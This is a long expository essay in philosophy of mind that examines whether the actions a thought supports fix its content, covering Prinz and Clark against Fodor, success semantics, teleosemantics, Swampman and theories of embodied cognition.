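Prinz and Clark responded by giving up the requirement that people have identical concepts. Ana and her brother can agree, disagree and cook together if their concepts of an egg are similar enough. Fodor and Lepore objected, roughly, that two concepts can be similar only if something about them is the same. If two people's concepts of milk are similar because both people believe that milk is white and drinkable, then both must have the concepts WHITE and DRINKABLE. If they have only similar versions of those concepts, we have to ask again what makes those versions similar.

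A theory based on abilities can at least begin to answer this. An experimenter could compare how wide two people open their fingers to pick up an egg, or how hard they squeeze, without assuming that they share any concepts. But people would probably make much the same movements with a painted wooden egg. To distinguish EGG from WOODEN EGG, we would have to compare what people do when they want breakfast, which means describing their thoughts again.

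Similarity also works differently from identity. Suppose two people count as sharing a concept if each has ten abilities and they have at least seven in common.

- Ana has abilities 1 to 10.
- Her brother has abilities 3 to 12.
- Their cousin has abilities 5 to 14.

Ana and her brother have eight abilities in common, and so do her brother and the cousin. Ana and the cousin have only six in common. So Ana shares the concept with her brother, and he shares it with the cousin, but Ana and the cousin don't share it. This couldn't happen if sharing a concept meant having the very same one.

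This hardly matters in a kitchen, but it matters more in long chains of reasoning. Fodor complained that holism turns *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", into a fallacy of ambiguity, because accepting the conclusion changes the concepts in the premises. Someone who appeals to similarity can reply that the change is tiny, like the change in a person's weight between breathing in and breathing out. That reply is reasonable for thoughts about eggs, but it is harder to accept for a thousand-step proof about prime numbers, where we want to say that "prime" means exactly the same in the last line as in the first.

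### Boiling eggs

Besides defending pragmatism, Prinz and Clark gave examples meant to show that what we do with a thought affects what it is about. One concerns an inactivist about boiling eggs, for whom thinking about boiling eggs is separate from being ready to do anything about them. Suppose Ana's lodger is like this.

The story can be filled in several ways, and not all of them help Prinz and Clark. If the lodger dislikes eggs, he may never boil one, but he would still turn down the gas if the pan boiled over, so he has plenty of the relevant dispositions. If he has never learned to boil an egg, he can still think about boiling one, just as most people can think about heart surgery without being able to perform it.

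Prinz and Clark need a more extreme version. The lodger sees the pan boiling over, doesn't want a mess, and does nothing. If someone asks him what is on the stove, he doesn't reply. He has never done anything that his supposed thoughts about boiling eggs would help to explain, so it is hard to see why we should say that he has such thoughts.

But this may be because we have no evidence of them. Fodor would say that what someone thinks is separate from how we find out about it. The example also removes more than action. Suppose the lodger silently works out that the eggs will be hard in ten minutes, and is privately astonished when one turns out runny. It now seems much more natural to say that he was thinking about boiling eggs, although he still hasn't done anything. Perhaps the first description seemed so odd because his thought had no effects at all, even on his other thoughts. If so,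 the example supports the view that a thought's content depends on its role in the thinker's mind, but doesn't show that this role has to include action.

Prinz and Clark's own account of composition creates a further problem. Suppose the lodger fries eggs and boils potatoes, and is inactive only about boiling eggs. By their standard he has EGG and BOILING, and he can combine concepts when he needs to, so he can think about boiling eggs. To cause trouble for Fodor, the lodger would have to be inactive about everything, which would make him a pure reflector.

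### The finger and the cursor

In another of their examples, a brain signal at first means "wiggle the finger". It is then used to control a computer, and it comes to mean "move the cursor". The signal is the same, but its content has changed, apparently because it now does a different job.

This is a better example because it suggests how content could depend on use in detail. It is also a problem for Fodor. According to *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts* (2012), he held, roughly, that a symbol's content is determined by what reliably causes it. Commands don't fit this pattern well. A command to wiggle a finger normally comes before the wiggling, and it would mean the same if the finger had gone to sleep. The obvious way to explain its meaning is by what it is supposed to bring about.

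Fodor could reply that the signal only carries out Ana's decision, so it doesn't count as a thought. On this view, her thought is "I'll move the cursor", which uses the concepts CURSOR and MOVE, and CURSOR gets its content from cursors on screens, as COW does from cows.

On the first morning, someone tries to wiggle a finger and the cursor jumps. We would naturally call this an accident and say that the signal still means "wiggle the finger". After a few weeks, the person moves the cursor on purpose without thinking about fingers, and the signal's meaning has changed. Its immediate effect can't be enough to give it its content, because then the meaning would have changed as soon as someone connected the wires. Something else must contribute, such as practice, watching the screen, or the person's intentions. But these all change along with the use, so we can't tell from this example which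 of them is responsible.

It does show that a vehicle's content can change when its use changes. Fodor could accept this and say that the new use *caused* the change. The word "mouse" gained a second meaning because people used it for a computer accessory, but philosophers can still disagree about what that meaning consists in. And even if use does fix the content of commands, beliefs might be different. Ana's belief that there is milk in the fridge isn't an instruction to do anything in particular.

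### The bottle cap

The bottle cap example seems to avoid this difficulty. Two people playing chess find that a pawn is missing and use a bottle cap instead. Whatever its shape or history, the cap is a pawn in this game because the players move it and capture with it as they would a pawn. Being a pawn here clearly consists in being used this way, and is not a further fact that the use causes.

The bottle cap example would support Prinz and Clark's view if inner symbols were like bottle caps, but being a pawn differs from being about pawns in two important ways. The cap has a role in the game, but it has no content that could be true or false. It also has this role only because the players agreed to treat it as a pawn, which they couldn't have done without already having the concept PAWN. Nobody inside Ana's head agrees to treat a pattern of brain activity as standing for milk. Prinz and Clark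 could fairly answer that something can have a use without anyone's understanding it, as a heart valve does. But then the chess players no longer help explain how a symbol gets its content, and we need some other account of what makes one use of a symbol the correct one.

The relevant kind of use isn't bodily either. Strong players can play blindfold by calling out their moves, and someone can play both sides of a game in her head. Her imaginary pawns still have the role of pawns because they obey the same rules, even though she does nothing that affects her surroundings. So the bottle cap example supports the view that a symbol's place in a system makes it what it is. Minimal concept pragmatists already held something like this about inference, and this view would allow a pure reflector to think.

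### From what brains are for to what thoughts are about

The examples were meant to support a larger argument about evolution. Prinz and Clark say that in the real world thinking is "always and everywhere about doing", and that brains exist to steer creatures with bodies through a complicated physical world. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Brains evolved because they guide action.
2. So the function of thinking, in evolved creatures, is to guide action.
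3. So the contents of evolved creatures' thoughts depend constitutively on the actions those thoughts support.

The word "about" in their slogan can introduce either a purpose or a subject, so readers can easily take the slogan to claim more than the first two steps justify. A nurse who says that nursing is about helping people is describing its purpose, while a book about nursing has nursing as its subject. Thinking may always have doing as its purpose, but content depends on the second sense of "about", and in that sense Ana's thought that there is milk in the fridge is about milk.

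The second step is also open to question, since something can have effects that evolution didn't select it for. Even if we accept it, the third step doesn't follow. People make walking maps to guide walkers, and wouldn't make them if nobody walked, but it doesn't follow that what a map represents depends on the walks it supports. A map that shows the bridge north of the church is accurate if the bridge is north of the church, whether people use the map to reach the bridge, to avoid it, or for something other than walking. The map is useful to people with different plans partly because its content doesn't depend on their plans.

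Someone who accepts the third step will rightly say that a map is a poor comparison, since a map gets its content from people and thoughts don't get theirs from anyone. So we need a theory of how an inner state could get its content from the job it does, and evolution can't be the whole of that theory.

There are also thoughts that don't seem to support any particular action, such as the thought that an odd number of dinosaurs were alive on a certain day. Prinz and Clark say that some of the actions thoughts support are more "recondite" than others. A person who believed that the number was odd could say so, or bet on it. But anyone with a language can act on any thought in this way, and the best explanation of why the person says "odd" seems to be that they already think it. If saying what one thinks is enough, the claim that every thought supports some action becomes nearly empty, and if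 it isn't, the dinosaur thought looks like a counterexample. Perhaps the dinosaur thought gets its content from its parts, such as ODD and ANIMAL, which get theirs from more practical thoughts.

### "Non-unique but vitally important"

Prinz and Clark conclude cautiously that in every case the contents of thoughts "look to depend, in some non-unique but vitally important way", on the actions they support. "Non-unique" seems to mean that other things also contribute to content. This qualification is sensible, since two people who do very different things with milk can both think about it.

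The phrase leaves open whether content could exist without any contribution from doing. Similarly, oxygen and wood are both vitally important to a log fire, and the fire doesn't depend uniquely on either. But no fire could burn without oxygen, while coal could have replaced the wood.

If action is like the oxygen, nothing that can't act has thoughts with content, and a pure reflector is impossible. If action is like the wood, it helps give our thoughts their content, but something else could do the same for another kind of being. Fodor could accept the second more easily, though he would still have to admit that his account leaves out something important about people. The cursor and bottle cap examples don't show which is right, and an argument based on how evolved creatures happen to be can hardly show that a pure reflector that didn't evolve is impossible.

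In a review of Alva Noë's book *Action in Perception*, Prinz (2006) rejected Noë's thesis that visual experience depends on dispositions to move. He argued that vision can work independently of motor responses, and concluded that its relation to action is causal, not constitutive. This doesn't contradict the 2004 paper, which is about thoughts. But if Ana could *see* that there is milk in the fridge without being ready to do anything about it, it is unclear why she couldn't also *think* it. This question matters especially for Prinz if concepts are built out of stored perceptions.

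### The other commentators and Fodor's reply

The rest of the symposium was mostly about other topics. Peacocke, whose account of AND Fodor had attacked, defended the role of correctness in thought. He argued that this role doesn't make facts about minds depend on an interpreter, as Fodor feared, because judgment aims at truth. Ana's judgment that there is milk in the fridge is wrong if there isn't any, even if nobody is there to say so. He also denied that either the theory of concepts or the theory of knowledge comes first, since each relies on distinctions drawn from the other. A pure reflector could make judgments that aim at truth, so his defence of correctness doesn't directly support Prinz and Clark.

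Daniel Weiskopf and William Bechtel argued that Fodor was wrong to find a circle in sorting and another in inferring. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* agrees about logical words like "and", and adds that Fodor had supplied the remedy decades earlier. A functional or computational definition specifies what a state does, and doesn't require whatever is in that state to understand the definition. An AND gate, for example, is a circuit component whose output is on only when both its inputs are on. We need the concept of conjunction to describe the gate, which can work without it. Fodor would presumably say that this is why the gate isn't thinking.

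Rey also feared that if neither sorting nor inference can explain what it is to have a concept, Fodor would be left with a Cartesian "first-person meaning mysticism", on which thinkers just know what they mean and nobody can say how. Still, Rey conceded that psychologists could reasonably leave meaning unanalysed for now and study the mind anyway.

Fodor answered his critics in *Reply to commentators* (2004). In *Concepts*, Rives (2005) quotes Fodor as saying that we may eventually have to choose between a theory of concepts useful for epistemology and one useful for understanding how the mind works. Fodor says this wouldn't surprise him, because epistemology is about how people ought to think and psychology isn't. Rives takes Peacocke's work to represent the first approach and Fodor's the second.

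This reply has some force against Peacocke, but less against Prinz and Clark, who, like Fodor, were trying to understand how the mind works, and who thought that brains work by guiding action. Fodor might say that their view is still normative, because he thought that knowing how to do something meant having one's attempts succeed properly. On his view, an ability to crack eggs is an ability to crack them successfully. But Prinz and Clark could drop the requirement of success and appeal instead to the actions a person is disposed to attempt. Rives's judgment pragmatism makes a similar change for inference, and he reaches it from Fodor's side of the choice, by asking what psychologists need concepts for.

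## How could action settle what a thought is about?

Prinz and Clark still needed a theory of how thoughts could get their content from what they help us do. Philosophers have developed two main ones. According to *success semantics*, a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. According to *teleosemantics*, content comes from the functions that evolution or learning has given to inner states, or to the systems that make and use them. Both theories connect content with action, but they differ on whose actions matter and when.

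### The chicken and the caterpillars

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched success semantics in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey suggested we could say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. Avoiding them is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous, because otherwise the chicken misses a meal, and this makes the belief a belief about poison.

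The chicken can do only one thing about caterpillars and has one obvious interest at stake. People have more options and more interests. Someone who shared the chicken's belief but wanted to murder a rival might collect the caterpillars. Ramsey himself set aside the chicken's kind of belief and discussed beliefs that people express in words.

J. T. Whyte added desires to the account in 1990. He proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action caused by the belief and any desire will fulfil that desire. Suppose Ana is in a brain state, B, and we don't yet know what it represents.

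- When Ana wants white coffee, B makes her go to the fridge and pour from the carton in the door. This works if the carton contains milk, but it also works if it contains oat drink.
- When Ana wants to make soft cheese, B makes her heat what is in the carton and add lemon juice. This works with milk, but oat drink won't turn into cheese.

The coffee leaves it open whether B is about milk or oat drink, and the cheese rules out oat drink. Cream might do for both, so we would need another desire, perhaps for a long cold drink, to rule that out. Milk on the doorstep wouldn't help with any of these, because B sends Ana to the fridge. As we add desires, the condition that would make all her actions succeed narrows down to there being milk in the fridge. (The formula has to mean the least demanding such condition. "There is milk in the fridge and it is raining in Lisbon" would guarantee success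 just as well.)

On Whyte's formula, Ana and her allergic neighbour can have the same belief even though they do different things with milk, as long as their actions succeed under the same condition. If the neighbour wants to avoid a rash without wasting food, and throws the carton away, she succeeds only if it contains milk.

### Where do desires get their contents?

Whyte's formula explains what beliefs are about in terms of when desires are fulfilled, so it presupposes that desires already have contents. We could say that a desire is for whatever the resulting actions would bring about if the person's beliefs were true. But then the contents of beliefs and desires depend on each other, and neither can be settled first. Suppose Ana pours something from a carton into her coffee. She may want white coffee and believe the carton contains milk, or she may want to ruin the coffee and believe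 the carton contains washing-up liquid. If we can adjust both the belief and the desire, any action fits any number of belief-desire pairs.

Whyte tried to break the circle by appealing to reward. He proposed that a basic desire is for whatever would make it go away in a manner that encourages the person to act the same way next time. Both parts matter. As *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* observes, a pint of sour milk can get rid of a desire for food, but it won't encourage anyone to repeat the experience when they are next hungry. A good lunch does both. Whyte could then proceed in three steps:

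1. Reward determines the contents of basic desires.
2. Those contents, together with the formula, determine the truth conditions of beliefs.
3. Those truth conditions determine the contents of all other desires, such as wanting to finish a doctorate.

Whyte saw that a desire can be fulfilled without being rewarded, and vice versa. If a friend slips some cherries into a woman's handbag, her desire to have cherries is fulfilled, but if she never notices, she gets no reward that would encourage her to repeat an action. Another woman wants real cherries but is happy with imitations and keeps buying them. Whyte suggested identifying what a person wants by asking what would still be rewarding however much their senses improved. But the ability to tell real cherries from fakes is relevant here and the ability to see their atoms isn't, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning that she wants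 cherries. A sharper sense of taste might also change her desire, so that she no longer wanted the cherries she enjoys now.

It may be better to start with desires for sensations, such as the desire for an itch to stop. When the itch stops, the desire is fulfilled and the scratching is rewarded, whether or not the person has any beliefs about it. Relief also can't be faked, because anything that felt exactly like relief would be relief.

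The second step would still cause trouble. Whyte's formula applies to *any* desire, but at that stage only the basic ones have contents. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out that the principle for the remaining desires relies on the truth conditions of beliefs, while the principle for beliefs relies on the fulfilment of desires. We could restrict the formula to basic desires at first and work upwards. That might get us to beliefs about milk, but nobody has shown in detail how to get from itches and hunger to beliefs about prime numbers.

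### No belief acts alone

Ana rightly believes there is milk in the fridge, but she mistakes gravy for coffee. When she pours in the milk, she doesn't get white coffee, even though her belief about the milk is true. Every action comes from many beliefs at once, so one true belief does little to guarantee success. The philosopher Robert Brandom raised this kind of problem in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994).

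Success semantics may be able to handle this. If a coffee and a bun cost £5, and a coffee and two buns cost £7, we can infer that a bun costs £2, even if the café never sells one separately. Similarly, B combines with different beliefs on different occasions, and we can look for what it contributes to the conditions for success each time. This works only if B makes the same contribution in every combination, just as a bun has to cost the same on every bill. Fodor assumed something similar about the symbols of thought, and Wilson's cannonball routine gives some reason to doubt it.

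Ignorance is harder to deal with, because Ana could be right about the milk, the coffee and everything else she has a view about, and still fail because the floor gives way. If we add the soundness of the floor to the content of B, then B is no longer just about milk. Whyte suggested that people also believe, in effect, that there are no impediments. But an impediment is anything that prevents success. If Ana's belief that there are none is true, she will succeed whatever else she believes, so her other beliefs seem to contribute nothing.

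Partial belief is a further problem. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is only half confident that something is the case. She may well accept a free bet that pays $500 if it is *not* the case. Her action will then succeed if what she half believes is false. A defender could ask what Ida would do if she were certain. But she would then be in a different state, and we would need to explain why the two states have the same content.

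González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the problems of success semantics remain unsolved. The theory also reverses a familiar explanation. We would normally say that Ana got her coffee because her belief was true, but success semantics explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions, as *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out. On this view, the concept SNOW refers to snow because of its distinctive role in helping actions that concern snow succeed. It then sounds rather empty to say that an action succeeded because the belief behind it was true, though it need not be completely empty. Saying that a meal was good because the cook is skilled connects it with other meals, even if being a skilled cook just means being able to produce good ones.

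If success semantics could overcome these difficulties, it would give Prinz and Clark nearly everything they wanted. The content of a belief would depend constitutively on what the thinker is disposed to do *now*, and a being with no dispositions to act would have no beliefs. But they would have to restrict "action" to what affects the thinker's surroundings. If silent calculation also counted, a motionless being that wanted to know how many primes there are below a hundred could succeed or fail, and its beliefs could have contents on Whyte's formula too.

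### What is the frog's eye telling its tongue?

Teleosemantics starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise. On this view, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why such things still exist. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say that something has gone wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of teleosemantics hope to explain mistakes in thought in a similar way.

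David Papineau's 1984 version is close to success semantics but uses evolution to break the circle. A desire is for food because natural selection favoured it for getting people fed. If this desire combines with a belief to send someone to the fridge, and the trip will satisfy the desire only if there is food there, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

This works well for common desires with a long history, but less well for new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so natural selection can't have favoured the desire for its effects. Papineau could say that the new desire gets its content from the concepts in it, and that these got theirs from older desires and beliefs. But he would then have to explain why the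 new desire is built out of concepts while the belief about the fridge isn't.

Ruth Millikan, whose theory also dates from 1984, concentrates on the *consumer* of a representation, the system that uses it. Frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark things that move past them. When something like this goes by, a state occurs in the frog's visual system and sets off the tongue. To find out what the state represents, Millikan asks what the prey-catching system that uses it has done in the past:

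1. Ancestral prey-catching systems helped frogs survive by getting food into them, which is why frogs still have such systems.
2. On the occasions when this worked, there was food where the tongue landed.
3. So the state represents that there is frog food there.

A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. Such mistakes could even be more common than successes. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) compares the frog's snapping to the reflex that makes us blink when something comes near the eye. Most blinks may be unnecessary, but the reflex survives because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye.

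Karen Neander looks instead at how the state is produced. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to nutrition. It selected the frog's visual system for producing the state in response to something small, dark and moving, and on her view this is what the state represents. Light reaching the frog's eye also helps produce the state, but the state isn't about the light, because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the moving object.

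| What the frog snaps at | Millikan's verdict | Neander's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark pellet moving past | Mistaken | Correct |
| Its own leg, after brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to challenge views like Millikan's. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a certain brain state whenever they saw something red. They liked this, so they climbed a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and this kept them away from the snorf, predators that hunted in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped them escape. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and Millikan accepts this. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk up to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of them. On Neander's theory, the state just represents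 red, which seems to explain the walk better.

Critics have also asked why the frog's state, on Millikan's theory, doesn't represent *uninfected* food, since flies carrying fatal diseases didn't benefit ancestral frogs. Neander's theory avoids this problem because frogs can't see whether a fly is infected. She also argues that scientists who study vision need contents like hers, because those scientists first explain how an animal detects the visible features of things. But her view applies directly only to perception, and Millikan has pointed out that tomorrow never causes our thoughts about it.

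Millikan's theory would serve Prinz and Clark better than Neander's, because on hers what the frog does with the state helps determine what the state is about. On Neander's theory, snapping at flies helps explain why the visual system survived, but the content depends on what the system is supposed to respond to. Neander's theory is closer to Fodor's causal theory, with evolutionary history in place of asymmetric dependence.

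### Saying what is so and what to do

Ana may use a list with "milk" on it as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what she has bought. If there is no milk in her bag, the mistake is in her shopping if the list is a guide, and in the list if it is a record. Millikan takes this example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the first use *directive* and the second *descriptive*. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive.

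Millikan argues that some representations both describe a situation and direct action. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call works only if there is food, so it describes the situation, and its function is to make the chicks come, so it also directs them. The chicks probably run in direct response to the call, without forming a belief about food, remembering that they are hungry and concluding that they should go to it. Millikan calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. Her other examples include the dance honeybees use to show each other where nectar is and, more tentatively, human intentions. If Ana intends to go shopping at six, the same inner state may both get her to the shop and let her plan dinner for seven.

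These states fit Prinz and Clark's view best, because nobody could say what the hen's call means to the chicks without mentioning what it gets them to do. But Millikan thinks that they are more primitive than beliefs, and that an animal with beliefs must also be able to combine a goal with a description of how things are and infer what to do. This lets it store information it has no immediate use for.

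Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help her stay dry only if the umbrella is there. It can also help her work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and this inference will come out right in the proper way only if the umbrella is there. So reasoning can be one of the uses that determine a belief's content. However, Millikan also holds that a purely descriptive representation is ultimately useless unless it can combine with goals. If nobody's reasoning had ever led to anything useful, natural selection would not have favored it. On this account, a belief's content depends on a history in which beliefs guided action, and it may not matter whether this particular thinker can act on it, just as a heart that never beats still has the function of pumping blood.

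### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content depends on a history of selection, he has no beliefs about the house, the friends or anything else. Davidson's own theory had the same result because it also made content depend on history, though not on biological functions.

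Many people find this very hard to accept. Supporters of teleosemantics have replied in two ways. Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of petrol changes. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, and we would be mistaken to call it broken, though we are tempted to. Dretske thought we make a similar mistake when we take Swampman's brain states to represent things.

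Millikan and Neander argue that our intuitions about such cases aren't good evidence. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, people would have applied the word "water" to any liquid that looked and behaved like water, and they would have been wrong if its composition was different. Perhaps having thoughts also depends on something hidden, in this case a creature's history, and Swampman only looks like a thinker. On this view, we should choose the theory that best explains the thoughts of creatures that exist, and then accept its implications for Swampman.

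This is a reasonable way to defend a scientific theory, but it is harder to accept when we consider consciousness. Suppose Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson because he has the same brain. When Swampman looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to him that something red is in front of him, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske would deny that Swampman is conscious. Other supporters of teleosemantics have to explain how things can seem a certain way to someone whose mental states can't be right or wrong.

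Swampman is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to use teleosemantics to defend Prinz and Clark. He can do anything with an egg that Davidson can, so if concepts are complexes of abilities, he has the concept EGG as soon as he comes into existence. But if concepts get their contents from history, he lacks it, whatever he can do. "Content depends on action" can therefore mean that content depends on a thinker's present abilities or that it depends on the thinker's history, and a theory that supports one of these claims may be evidence against the other.

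### Functions that a creature can acquire in its own lifetime

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) reduces this conflict. Shea starts from *task functions*, his term for outcomes that a system produces robustly (from different starting points and in different conditions) and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the contribution the outcome makes to the individual's survival. Deliberate design can also give a system task functions. Because learning counts, it makes sense to ask whether training gives language models such functions.

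For example, a rat can find its way to a feeding place from several parts of a maze, and it keeps doing so because it has found food there before. Cells in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, are active when it is in particular places, and the connections between these cells correspond to how those places are arranged. On Shea's account, such a correlation or correspondence gives the cells' activity its content if it helps to explain how the rat reaches the food. Whether the activity represents the place correctly then helps to explain why the rat succeeds or fails. So Shea keeps the idea that accurate representation explains success, an order of explanation that success semantics threatened to reverse.

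On this view too, Swampman has no contents in his first moments, but he can acquire them without an evolutionary history. Once he has burned his hand on a pan and learned to use a cloth, or has stayed alive because he found food, he begins to have task functions.

Shea's account depends on two things that the debate about action tends to confuse. It is appropriate to explain a system in terms of content because of what the system achieves. But what a particular inner state represents depends largely on what it correlates or corresponds with, and on how the system uses that relation. If the rat learns to run *away* from the feeding place because it has received shocks there, the same cells can still represent the same place. Shea also limits his theory to the kind of representations that neuroscientists find in brains, and leaves conscious thoughts and ordinary beliefs for another occasion,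 so Prinz and Clark can't simply apply it to Ana's thought about the milk.

### One belief and many actions

If Ana believes there is milk in the fridge, she may go and get it, tell a guest to help himself, or move the milk before defrosting the fridge. No particular action goes with the belief. Different beliefs can also lead to the same action. Someone may open a fridge because they believe it contains milk, because they believe the bulb has failed, or because the day is hot and they believe the air inside is cold. A theory that identifies each belief with a readiness for some particular action will be wrong about nearly all beliefs.

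Clark had already considered a version of this problem in *Being There* (1997), which discusses *action-oriented representations*, inner states that both describe a situation and prepare a response to it. One of his examples was a robot built by Maja Matarić that finds its way around by following walls. It records each landmark as a combination of what its sensors detect and how it is moving. A corridor, for instance, is something that stays close on both sides while the robot travels straight ahead. The map also steers the robot, so the robot doesn't need a separate planner to read the map and decide what to do.

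Pete Mandik, who cites Clark's book for the notion, describes an experiment in which movement contributes to perception in a similar way. People wear a single stimulator on one fingertip and move a pen across a tablet. The pen controls a cursor on a screen that only the experimenter can see, and the stimulator signals when the cursor is touching part of a hidden figure. They can identify broken lines and curves. A touch on one fingertip has no shape, so they must be combining what they feel with information about where their hand has moved. But that information could be a cause of the perception of a curve without being part of its content. Once someone has recognised the curve, they can describe it, draw it much larger or compare it with another one without repeating the original hand movements.

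Clark recognised that action-oriented representations have a drawback. They are quick and take little computation when an animal or a robot always uses the same information for the same purpose. But if it needs to know where something is for many purposes, a single map that isn't tied to any particular action, and that various routines can use, may be more efficient. Ana's knowledge of her kitchen seems to be more like such a map. She can use it to fetch the milk, to direct a guest over the phone, or to wonder whether a bigger fridge would fit.

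Success semantics can allow for such neutral states because it bases content on what all the actions have in common. Millikan can too, because she thinks beliefs guide action only through inference. So the fact that one belief supports many actions doesn't refute the view that content depends on action, but it does change what the view can claim. The hen's call would mean something else to the chicks if it made them hide, whereas Ana's belief would still be about milk in the fridge if she gave up coffee, developed an allergy and never opened the door again. The more uses a thought has, the less its content depends on any one of them, and the more it depends on whatever makes the thought fit the way things are.

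## Which theories of embodied cognition make action part of thought?

Theories of embodied cognition give action very different roles, so they may not all support Prinz and Clark. According to *Embodied dynamics of creative placemaking*, they generally agree that thinking involves some coupling between people and their surroundings, but disagree about how far it involves mental representations. *Ambivalent Tolman* reports the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's distinction between weak and strong versions. Weak versions emphasise how the brain represents the body, which it could do even if the body never moved. Enactivists go further and hold that an organism's engagement with its surroundings is part of cognition itself.

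The four claims from the start were that (a) brains evolved to guide action, (b) a child must act in order to learn to think, (c) the actions a thought can support help to give it its content, and (d) nothing that cannot act can think. Sorted by these claims, the main theories look roughly like this:

| Theory | Role of action | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded cognition | One source of the materials that make up concepts | (b) for some concepts, and perhaps (c) for concepts of movements |
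| Sensorimotor theory | Perceiving requires knowing how movement changes stimulation | A version of (c) about perception |
| Enactivism | Having a mind requires a living thing's activity in its surroundings | (d), in a broad sense of "act" |
| Radical enactivism | Basic minds consist in skilled activity, which has no content | Something like (d), but not (c) |
| Active inference | One of two ways to reduce prediction error | Something close to (a) |

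### Grounded cognition

Fodor's symbols resemble words in that MILK needn't look, feel or taste anything like milk. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, called such symbols *amodal* and argued that we have little direct evidence that they exist. He proposed that thinking reuses the brain states we have when we perceive things. In Ana's case it would work like this:

1. Ana sees, lifts and drinks milk, and the sensory and motor areas of her brain respond.
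2. She attends to part of the experience, such as the whiteness or the weight of the carton, and her brain stores a record of that part.
3. Records of the same kind accumulate and form what Barsalou calls a *simulator*.
4. When she later thinks about milk at her desk, the simulator partly reactivates the same areas.

Some simulators come from movement, such as those for lifting and running. Others come from the senses, such as the one for purring, or from a person's awareness of their own states, such as the one for hunger.

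Barsalou's main objection to amodal symbols was that nobody had explained how the brain turns a perception of a dog into an arbitrary symbol, or how that symbol is later connected back to dogs. If the symbol works by calling up perceptual memories of dogs, the memories are enough and the symbol is unnecessary. Fodor could reply that his causal theory connects DOG with dogs without using memories. He could add that a memory image has a similar problem. Ana's image of a white liquid in a glass would fit milk, paint or the liquid in a magician's trick, so something besides the image has to make it an image of milk. Barsalou's proposal is mainly about what the vehicles of thought are made of, and two people could agree about that but disagree about what gives the vehicles their content.

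Prinz defended a similar view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002) and combined it with a causal theory of content. He later described thinking as "seeing with closed eyes and acting without moving", meaning that to plan something is to imagine doing it without carrying it out. But imagining an action is not acting in the sense that matters here, and it is only one of the ingredients of thought. Someone who could see and hear but had never been able to move would lack a simulator for the effort of lifting, and might have to build LIFT from the sight of other people lifting things, but would have no trouble with WHITE and PURR. So Prinz's theory of concepts seems to allow for a pure reflector, provided that it can perceive. If anything rules one out, it is the further claim about content that he and Clark made in 2004.

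*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) argues that Barsalou's theory and conceptual metaphor theory became too elaborate too early and now hold the field back. According to conceptual metaphor theory, people build abstract concepts out of a few simple patterns drawn from interacting with their surroundings. For example, a child who keeps putting things into cups and boxes might later use the same pattern to think about being "in" trouble. This gives action a bigger part in how we acquire concepts, which is claim (b). Friedrich and his co-authors propose a minimalist framework instead. They consider it well supported that we represent concepts by reactivating "the bodily modalities". This idea is neutral about action, since sight and taste are bodily modalities too.

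### Seeing as a way of acting

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, gave action a much larger role in perception, though not in thought generally. They asked readers to imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has mixed up the cables, so that the lights and dials no longer make sense. The engineers can still press buttons, watch what changes, and gradually work out which lights depend on the cameras and which button turns the vessel.

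According to O'Regan and Noë, the brain is in the same position, because nothing in a nerve signal itself marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. The senses differ in how their signals change as we move. If Ana blinks, the stimulation from her eyes goes blank, but the hum of the fridge continues. If she walks towards the fridge, its image expands across her retina and the hum gets louder without changing pitch. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities *sensorimotor contingencies* and hold that seeing is a way of exploring the world that draws on a practical grasp of them.

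Their treatment of straight lines shows why the idea is attractive. When the eye moves along a long straight line, exactly the same receptors respond before and after the movement. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled or the retina were corrugated. A brain could therefore detect that the line is straight without containing anything straight.

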